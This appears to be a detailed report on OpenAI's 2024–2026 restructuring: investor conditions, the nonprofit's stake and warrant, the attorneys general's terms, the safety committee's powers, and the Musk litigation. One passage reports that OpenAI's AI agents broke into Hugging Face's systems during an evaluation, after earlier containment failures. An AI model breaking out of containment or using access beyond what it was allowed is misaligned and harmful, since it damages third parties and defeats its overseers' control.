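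In an April 2025 filing in its court dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI confirmed that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on conditions in case it failed to "simplify its capital structure". Some conditions would release them from funding commitments, and others would let them get their money back with interest. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the filing that month in its first letter to the attorneys general.

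The notes bypassed the main protections in OpenAI's operating agreement. The agreement's profit waivers protect well against an owner who wants a return, but a borrower has to repay a loan even if it puts its mission above profit.

OpenAI could have kept the cap without breaching any agreement by letting the two years run out, but it would have owed up to $6.6 billion plus interest. It expected revenue of $3.6 billion in 2024 and was losing more than $5 billion, so it would probably have had to raise the repayment from new investors, who would have asked why the previous ones were leaving.

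The board also had a choice when it took the money. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to find out whether the directors had formally approved a round with such conditions, and what information they had at the time. The request was sensible because accepting the notes gave the company a large financial reason to remove its own safeguards.

### December 2024: a nonprofit without control

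On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan that would have met both conditions. Its for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire its own staff and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

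OpenAI based its argument on the amount of money it needed. In 2019 it expected to need roughly $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

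Not For Private Gain disputed the last point. The board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and the plan would have removed the rule against favouring investors at the mission's expense.

In January 2025 the press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts this at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on whether one uses the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was then reportedly seeking or the October valuation. In exchange, the nonprofit would have given up control of OpenAI and its right to all profits above the caps.

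### SoftBank's second payment

On March 31, 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, valuing the company at $260 billion before the investment. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes two payments. The first was $10 billion in April, with no restructuring required. The second, planned for December, was up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and $10 billion if it had not. OpenAI had until the end of 2025 to complete the recapitalization, or until early 2026 in circumstances that SoftBank did not specify. SoftBank planned for other investors to provide $10 billion of the total.

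Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that described the reduction as SoftBank's option, so SoftBank might have been free to pay in full anyway. OpenAI could not count on that. If it missed the deadline, it stood to lose $20 billion from SoftBank's deal, and it might later have had to repay the October notes:

$$\$20\text{ billion} + \$6.6\text{ billion} = \$26.6\text{ billion},$$

before interest. That is more than seven times the revenue it had expected for 2024. The notes gave OpenAI until about October 2026, so SoftBank's terms also brought the practical deadline forward by roughly nine months.

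An economic waterfall is the order in which a company's owners share its profits. Levine (2025) explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that OpenAI's was hard to follow because employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft were entitled to different cash flows from its future profits. A new investor had to work out how much the earlier owners could take before estimating its own share. Investors could reasonably object to this on financial grounds. SoftBank's published condition does not mention the nonprofit's control, so OpenAI could keep that control and still collect the full $30 billion.

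### May 2025: control stays and the caps go

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It credited civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, with ordinary stock replacing the capped profits. Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Fortune reported that he also said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

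OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the nonprofit in control to prevent a hostile takeover by Musk. In February the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose. Voting rights that protect a mission from investors also help current managers block a buyer they don't want.

The nonprofit would have less control over a PBC than it had over the LLC, because it would choose the directors but no longer manage the business itself. Not For Private Gain cited a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court opinion to argue that a majority of the votes does not in itself amount to "active control". The directors' duty to the mission would also be weaker, since they would have to balance the mission against returns instead of putting it first.

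### The recapitalisation of October 28, 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general negotiated conditions, including a duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The table compares the old and new economic terms. The old percentages come from 2023 press reports, and OpenAI published the new ones.

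| | Capped-profit structure | From October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on investors' returns | A multiple that OpenAI negotiated with each investor | None |
| Nonprofit's ordinary share | About 2% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft's share | 49%, with capped returns | Roughly 27%, uncapped |
| Other investors and employees | 49%, with capped returns | 47%, uncapped |
| Nonprofit's further claim | All profits above the caps | A warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years |

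SoftBank then invested a further $22.5 billion on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors had asked for more than their planned share and put in $11 billion, which brought the total to $41 billion. SoftBank now owned about 11% of OpenAI, which a nonprofit still controlled.

The investors who bought the October 2024 notes must also have accepted the nonprofit's continued control, unless their condition was looser than Hu's sources described. Either way, investors got the profit caps removed but did not in the end insist on ending nonprofit control, the part of the December plan that would have most damaged the mission.

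### What the nonprofit would receive

OpenAI has not disclosed all the caps or how many shares the warrant covers, so any comparison needs assumptions. This one assumes that the company's whole value goes to its owners at once, with no debts to pay first. Under the old terms, the nonprofit is assumed to have a 2% share, and everyone else's caps to add up to $1 trillion. Under the new terms, the nonprofit has 26% and OpenAI is assumed to issue no more stock. The $1 trillion is a guess. It is ten times what the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could reportedly claim, and later investors put in much larger sums.

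Take first a company worth $500 billion, the value at which a 26% stake is worth $130 billion. No one reaches a cap, so under the old terms the nonprofit receives only its ordinary share:

$$0.02 \times \$500\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ billion}.$$

If the company were worth $10 trillion, the other owners' 98% would come to $9.8 trillion, but their caps would limit them to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would receive the other $9 trillion, compared with $2.6 trillion if it held a 26% stake instead.

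The result changes if the caps rose by 20% a year from 2025, as the press reported. Caps of $1 trillion would have grown to about $15.4 trillion after 15 years, so even a company worth $10 trillion would not reach them.

| OpenAI's value | Old terms, fixed caps | Old terms, after 15 years of 20% increases | 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
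| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $200 billion | $2.6 trillion |

With fixed caps, the old terms become better for the nonprofit once OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. If the two values in the table were the only possible outcomes, the old terms would bring in more on average as long as the chance of the higher one was above 1.8%. With rising caps, the result depends on how fast OpenAI grows. If OpenAI reached $10 trillion in five years, the caps would total about $2.5 trillion and the nonprofit would receive $7.5 trillion. If it took 15 years, the nonprofit would do better with the new stake.

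The nonprofit therefore gained in ordinary outcomes and gave up the most if a single company builds AGI and very quickly becomes enormously rich, which is the scenario OpenAI designed the caps for. OpenAI had said in May that it no longer expected one dominant developer. Someone who agrees has more reason to like the exchange than someone who still gives that scenario a few percent chance.

The nonprofit also gets money sooner. Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. Its old 2% share would have been worth only $10 billion at a company value of $500 billion.

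The Foundation's percentage can fall as OpenAI sells more stock. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. That is consistent with Not For Private Gain (2026), which put the stake at close to $200 billion in September.

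The Foundation could also receive less than its percentage if OpenAI did badly. OpenAI says all its owners hold the same type of traditional stock, but under its 2025 terms SoftBank was to receive preferred shares with a right to get its investment back first in a liquidation. If SoftBank still has that right, it would be paid before the Foundation.

### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The Foundation's becomes valuable only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when it expires, 15 years after the recapitalisation. That requires average growth of

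$$10^{1/15} - 1 \approx 16.6\%$$

a year. The further the price is above the threshold at that point, the more stock the Foundation receives.

In the $10 trillion case the share price has risen twentyfold. Assume that the fixed price is ten times the 2025 price. Each share under the warrant then brings a gain of half its value, so a warrant covering 1% of OpenAI's stock would be worth about

$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ trillion} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \$50\text{ billion}.$$

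The warrant could make up the $6.4 trillion difference from the old fixed-cap terms only if it covered more shares than the company has. The warrant gives the Foundation part of any extraordinary growth, whereas a fixed cap would have given it everything above the limit.

OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Microsoft owned slightly more stock than the Foundation at the closing, so that claim depends on the warrant paying out or on Microsoft's share falling.

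Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which might bias the committee that decides whether models are safe to release. The warrant seems a fairly small part of that problem. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price in 2040, which a nine-month delay in 2026 may not affect much. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate reason to prefer speed. If holding back the power-grid model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, or $5 billion, an owner with 2% would lose $100 million and the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion.

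The Foundation can reduce this conflict by selling its economic stake in OpenAI. Its control comes from separate Class N stock, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board (Fortune, 2026).

### Did the mission need capital on ordinary terms?

OpenAI told the court in April 2025 that all of its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to investors and staff. If a developer has to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, as the OpenAI Charter holds, then terms that drive away capital also harm the mission. Even with full control of the company, a nonprofit would have little influence over AGI if the company couldn't afford to compete.

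Not For Private Gain responds in its April letter that control and the mission's priority were part of the charitable purpose, not just ways of paying for it. It cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, for the rule that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. It argues that even a fair price would not make up for losing control, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI. It compares the December plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

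On the competitive argument, it also points out that humanity gains from OpenAI being first only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals. The main reason to expect that was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the December plan would have removed.

This argument is persuasive against the December plan, but less so against removing the caps, because a right to profits above a cap is a claim to money that a large enough stake could replace. Not For Private Gain accepted this in November 2025, when it wrote that it would be pleased if the stake and the warrant came close to the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, though it thought this unlikely. The April letter also concedes that OpenAI's structure puts it at a competitive disadvantage "by design", but does not estimate how large that disadvantage would have to be before the mission suffered.

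SoftBank's payment is good evidence that OpenAI could raise very large sums while a nonprofit controlled it. Microsoft had accepted a cap on the returns from its $13 billion investment, but nobody knows whether investors would have put in $41 billion with capped returns, because OpenAI agreed to remove the caps first.

SoftBank committed another $30 billion in February 2026, and its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists only customary closing conditions. But $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion in the same round depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus but had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*,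 2026).

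## The terms the attorneys general required, and the record since October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its recapitalisation, because both supervise the nonprofit that controls the company. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later, she and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object, each in return for about 20 commitments.

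Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the OpenAI Foundation dated October 27. Jennings set out nearly the same terms the next day in a Statement of No Objection.

The Foundation is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to the memorandum. If OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, ignored a term, California would probably have to sue the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court for failing to make the company comply. The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing, but a future attorney general could agree to end it. Members of the public are not parties and would have little chance of enforcing it.

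| Term | Where it sits | Who can enforce it | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors | PBC's charter, through Class N stock | The Foundation; the states, against the Foundation | A charter amendment that the Foundation approves, or the Foundation gives up the stock |
| The Foundation must approve changes that weaken its Class N stock | PBC's charter | The Foundation; the states, against the Foundation | A charter amendment that the Foundation approves |
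| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | PBC's charter | The Foundation and perhaps other stockholders; the states, less directly | A charter amendment that the Foundation approves |
| The SSC can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and a 2024 decision of the nonprofit's board | The Foundation; the states, against the Foundation | The Foundation and the PBC agree, after notice to California |
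| Two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board | The state documents | The states | The states agree |
| The PBC publishes a yearly report on its mission | The state documents | The states | The states agree |
| The states receive notice of major changes | The state documents | The states | The states agree |

### Appointing and removing directors

OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and the Foundation's board can remove them by its own vote. Others own 74% of the company's ordinary stock, but those shares do not elect any directors. Fortune (2026) treated this ownership share as control when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control".

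The other stockholders do have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found a provision in the PBC's charter that lets stockholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, the share of everyone else's stock needed is

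$$\frac{2/3}{0.74} \approx 90\%.$$

The figure is about 85% if the Foundation holds about 22%, its likely stake after the March 2026 funding round. The figure would fall to two-thirds if the Foundation sold all its ordinary stock. Selling would reduce the Foundation's financial interest in a fast release but would also make the directors it appoints easier to remove.

Investors who removed a director still could not choose the replacement. The PBC has nine directors, so investors could remove three in a year, and the Foundation could appoint three replacements with the same views.

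Class N stock therefore protects the board well from investors. Whether it also serves the mission depends on the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of them were loyal to the PBC, the stock would mainly strengthen their position against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

The PBC also adopted bylaws in October 2025 that make its chief executive harder to remove. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could remove Sam Altman. Removing him now takes the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's directors who are not employees, according to an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer that Shopifreaks reported. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree. A majority of the Foundation's board could in principle avoid this requirement by first replacing the PBC directors who objected.

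### Giving up or amending the Class N stock

As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its charter, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend the charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. The PBC also needs approval to create other stock that can elect directors, with an exception for one existing class, so investors cannot outvote the Foundation by issuing new shares to themselves.

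The Foundation's board can still give the stock up. The memorandum leaves that decision to the board, and Bonta obtained a right to notice rather than a veto. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

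The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. If he objected, he would have to persuade a court that the change broke the memorandum or that the Foundation's directors were violating their duties to the charity. Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case, but probably enough to ask a judge to pause the deal.

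An amendment that deleted only the mission-only clause might not trigger California's notice term, since it would leave the mission and the Class N rights unchanged. Delaware's notice term would presumably apply, because it covers "significant changes in corporate governance." The memorandum uses "will" for most other commitments but states that the PBC's charter "contains" this clause, so OpenAI could argue that in October 2025 it only described its charter and did not promise to keep the clause. Bonta would have a good answer, because he relied on that description when he agreed not to object, but clearer drafting would have avoided the argument.

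### Considering only the mission

Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The main basis for that claim is a clause in the PBC's charter that requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

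Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that without such a clause the PBC's directors would owe no overriding duty to the mission. The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a company's business except as the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Under that exception, a charter can give some of the board's powers, and the duties that go with them, to other people.

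The SSC's members are Foundation directors with a duty to the charitable mission. If they exercised a power that normally belongs to the PBC's board, a stockholder could argue that they had also taken on that board's duty to balance. The exclusive clause addresses that argument by covering the committee's decisions as well as the board's.

Section 141(a) is less certain to support the whole clause. The section plainly lets a charter change who makes a decision, but this clause also releases the same directors from the balancing duty in section 365(a). OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) lets a charter limit the board's authority as well as transfer it, and that a board with no authority to trade safety for profit has nothing to balance. Neither attorney general is likely to challenge a clause they both asked for, so a challenge would have to come from an investor, most likely after an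 expensive delay.

Until a court rules otherwise, the clause strongly protects cautious directors. If they hold back the power-grid model for nine months, an investor cannot complain that they ignored $2 billion in lost sales, because the charter forbade them to weigh stockholders' losses. The investor would have to argue that the clause is invalid or that the delay was unrelated to safety.

The clause is weaker as a restraint on directors who want to release the model. It bars them from considering stockholders' interest in the $2 billion, but it does not clearly stop them from reasoning that the mission itself needs the money, since OpenAI has long argued that it can influence AGI only if it stays at the frontier. Someone who challenged the release would have to prove the directors' actual reasons, and careful minutes would make that difficult.

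### What counts as "safety and security"?

The memorandum lists all decisions that SSC members make in that role among the issues on which directors may consider only the mission, but it does not define those issues. The SSC's role covers safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and a written decision of the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024 describes the committee's authority in more detail. OpenAI has not published that decision or the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders cannot determine the limits of the mission-only clause.

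The clause certainly covers a decision to release the power-grid model. It is harder to say whether it applies when directors divide computing power between safety research and a new product, set the safety staff's pay, or choose how quickly to resume training after an accident. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable in November 2025 that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. In September 2026 it asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

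The directors will usually be the first to decide whether an issue concerns safety. If they call a decision commercial, the ordinary balancing duty applies, and they may weigh stockholders' returns. The states may know more than the public, since OpenAI must give California the contract on the Safety and Security Committee's approval right and any material amendments to it.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

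Critics also point out that OpenAI's nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from its mission in a federal tax filing, after earlier annual filings had described AI that "safely" benefits humanity. Fortune reported the change in February 2026 and quoted Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who thought it signalled that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products".

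The change probably has no legal effect, because the memorandum ties the PBC's mission to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax return. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission between the restructuring and September 2026.

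*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company a year after the deal, therefore exaggerates when it claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The new wording could still matter as evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A court deciding what the mission requires would start with the certificate, but could also look at how OpenAI had described the mission elsewhere.

### The SSC's power to halt releases

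The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. So it could order the nine-month delay to the power-grid model without persuading the PBC's board. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, can only replace the directors who refuse to delay.

The power depends on a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors. The organisations could agree to narrow it, though the Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum itself grants that authority, so California could also sue over a change that removed it.

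According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. He said it had also held up other models by requesting more information before its final review, and he reported no pushback from the company.

The best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown comes from its own chair, and no details are public about which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before October 2025, so either request may date from the old structure. The lack of pushback could mean that the PBC accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

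In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an evaluation, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would oversee the investigation, but it has not said publicly whether the committee knew of earlier containment failures or took part in the decisions that preceded the break-in.

The SSC's role in OpenAI's later acts of caution is also unclear. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In an essay covered by Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding the model did not meet its safety standards. These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes give up, or at least postpone, revenue for safety, but not that the committee or the exclusive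 clause made it do so. As a company under investigation, it also had legal and commercial reasons for caution.

### One set of directors, two boards

When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn firsthand what the company is doing, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on managers to tell it.

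The Foundation's main power is to replace PBC directors who neglect the mission, but its own directors would have to use that power against themselves and judge their own earlier decisions. Transformer described these directors as largely deferring to Altman. The memorandum requires those who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

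The states required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, but both joined the PBC's board as well as the Foundation's. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the SSC and is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

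Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's term, which requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board. California's version, however, refers to a "current" Foundation director. OpenAI had also written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests that an existing director would give up a PBC seat, but none did. *OpenAI Report Card* still accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum, while calling it the bare minimum.

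Christiano may matter more as a member of the SSC than for board balance, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's work remains confidential.

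### Are the PBC's directors independent?

Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI easily meets the employment condition because Altman is the only employee on the board. The board itself decides whether any of its members has a compromising relationship.

Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten people who were Foundation directors before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer, and Vélez's and Vince's banks are customers too. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras stock.

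These ties create different incentives. A customer wants good models soon, but also models that will not embarrass or endanger it. The Cerebras holdings are more troubling because they give two directors a personal interest in how much computing power OpenAI buys. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, directors with a stake in the for-profit company could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The 2025 terms call for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but do not state what they must forbid.

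### Reports, meetings and the states' oversight

At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This is a gain for the public, because an ordinary Delaware PBC has to report only every two years and only to its stockholders. The first year ended in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The memorandum gives no exact date for the report and lets OpenAI decide what it contains, so a list of grants and products could meet the requirement.

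Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to publish the contract language on "safety and security", explain how the SSC had used its powers, and describe how directors handle their two roles. It also asked what OpenAI had done to prepare to keep its promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. That promise is weaker than most of the other terms because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It appears in the OpenAI Charter, which California requires the PBC to publish and whose principles Delaware requires it to use.

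The states receive more information than the public. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available to meet them every quarter. Not For Private Gain says this may produce more active supervision than before 2025, even though the Foundation now controls less of the business. The attorneys general can also argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duties if they kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

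Neither state is publicly known to have sued over the terms. *OpenAI Report Card* says California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, but the investigation could be based on other state laws. The investigation will be the first good indication of whether California intends to enforce the memorandum.

### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's replies

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 terms.

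| Judgment | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N stock; the SSC's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the states; the SSC's contractual approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; first annual report |
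| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |

The critics could confirm full compliance with only five terms. They presumed compliance with eight more because no public information suggested otherwise. Much of the arrangement is therefore visible only to OpenAI and the states.

Their most serious charge is that OpenAI may not be following the mission-only clause, but they infer this from its safety failures. The clause governs what directors may consider, and engineers can make a terrible mistake without any director having weighed stockholders' profits. Showing a breach would require evidence that directors accepted a known risk for commercial reasons, and outsiders don't have the board's minutes.

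The criticism about resources is stronger. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation had hired people for its grantmaking but still had no chief executive. It has the money to hire such staff. It reported holdings of about $167 billion at the end of 2025 in its first tax filing since the restructuring, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

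The memorandum also requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. The Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the SSC lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation has not insisted on getting them. Borrowed PBC employees would help, but they would be checking the work of colleagues they might later rejoin.

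Not For Private Gain also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not reflect the SSC's power to halt a release that the thresholds allow. OpenAI had also classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before adding the safeguards the framework was supposed to specify for that level. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime. The critics credited OpenAI for this but objected that the revision followed an incident it should have helped prevent.

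OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to the September assessment. Its longest answer to critics is its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent five months before the states settled the terms. In that letter, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that an earlier petition from nonprofits and labour leaders rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked in September 2026 what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026).

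Taylor's testimony in May 2026 comes closest to a reply on staffing. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". It makes sense for the company that trains the models to employ the safety researchers, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not mention that the states gave the Foundation the job of checking the PBC's safety work.

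In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and reaches the harsher conclusion that all three put money ahead of mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. This is too strong for OpenAI's safety decisions in 2026, which include costly delays as well as serious failures. It fits OpenAI's fundraising better, since investors obtained the uncapped returns they had asked for.

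### Would the terms survive a stock-market listing?

Since OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026, its executives have pointed to a listing in early 2027. In September, Altman cited safety concerns and said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

None of the states' main terms ends automatically when OpenAI goes public. The Class N stock and the mission-only clause remain in the charter unless the Foundation agrees to change them. The SSC's contract continues unless its parties amend or end it, and the memorandum has no exception for a public listing. But companies commonly rewrite their charters when they go public, so the Foundation's directors may soon have to decide which of the Foundation's rights to keep. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N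 powers and the SSC's rights would survive a listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gives.

New shares issued in a listing would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake, so removing a director would take a smaller proportion of the other stockholders' votes. Gathering the required 85% or so would still be very hard, because many small investors never vote.

More stockholders could also sue over the balancing duty, because the $2 million ownership threshold for listed companies would apply. It is unclear whether that threshold also covers suits over the mission-only clause, which replaces balancing on safety and security issues. If no special threshold applies, stockholders with smaller holdings could try to enforce the clause, subject to the usual rules for suits on a company's behalf.

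If OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors will need to know how far the SSC can delay the products they are funding. OpenAI would have to file its charter and bylaws with its prospectus, and probably the SSC agreement too if it is material to the business. These filings may therefore reveal the definition of "safety and security", which OpenAI has not made public.

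## Attempts to enforce OpenAI's mission in court, 2024 to 2026

The attorneys general negotiated their terms with OpenAI, so no court tested them. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business for private gain. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in February 2018. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, did rule on who may bring such a claim.

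### Who may sue a charity over its purpose

A charitable trust is a duty to use property for a stated charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce one in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one public office was impractical. It still barred suits by the general public, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Gonzalez Rogers recounted this history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw copy).

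Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code lets a charity's current directors, officers and members challenge a deal in which a director has a material financial interest, as long as the attorney general is joined in the case. A private person can do the same with the attorney general's permission. Musk tried to sue under this section with Shivon Zilis, another former member of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their claim in March 2025 because both had given up their membership and the attorney general had not authorised them to sue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Directors whom the board voted out would have faced the same obstacle, since OpenAI's 2017 bylaws ended their membership too.

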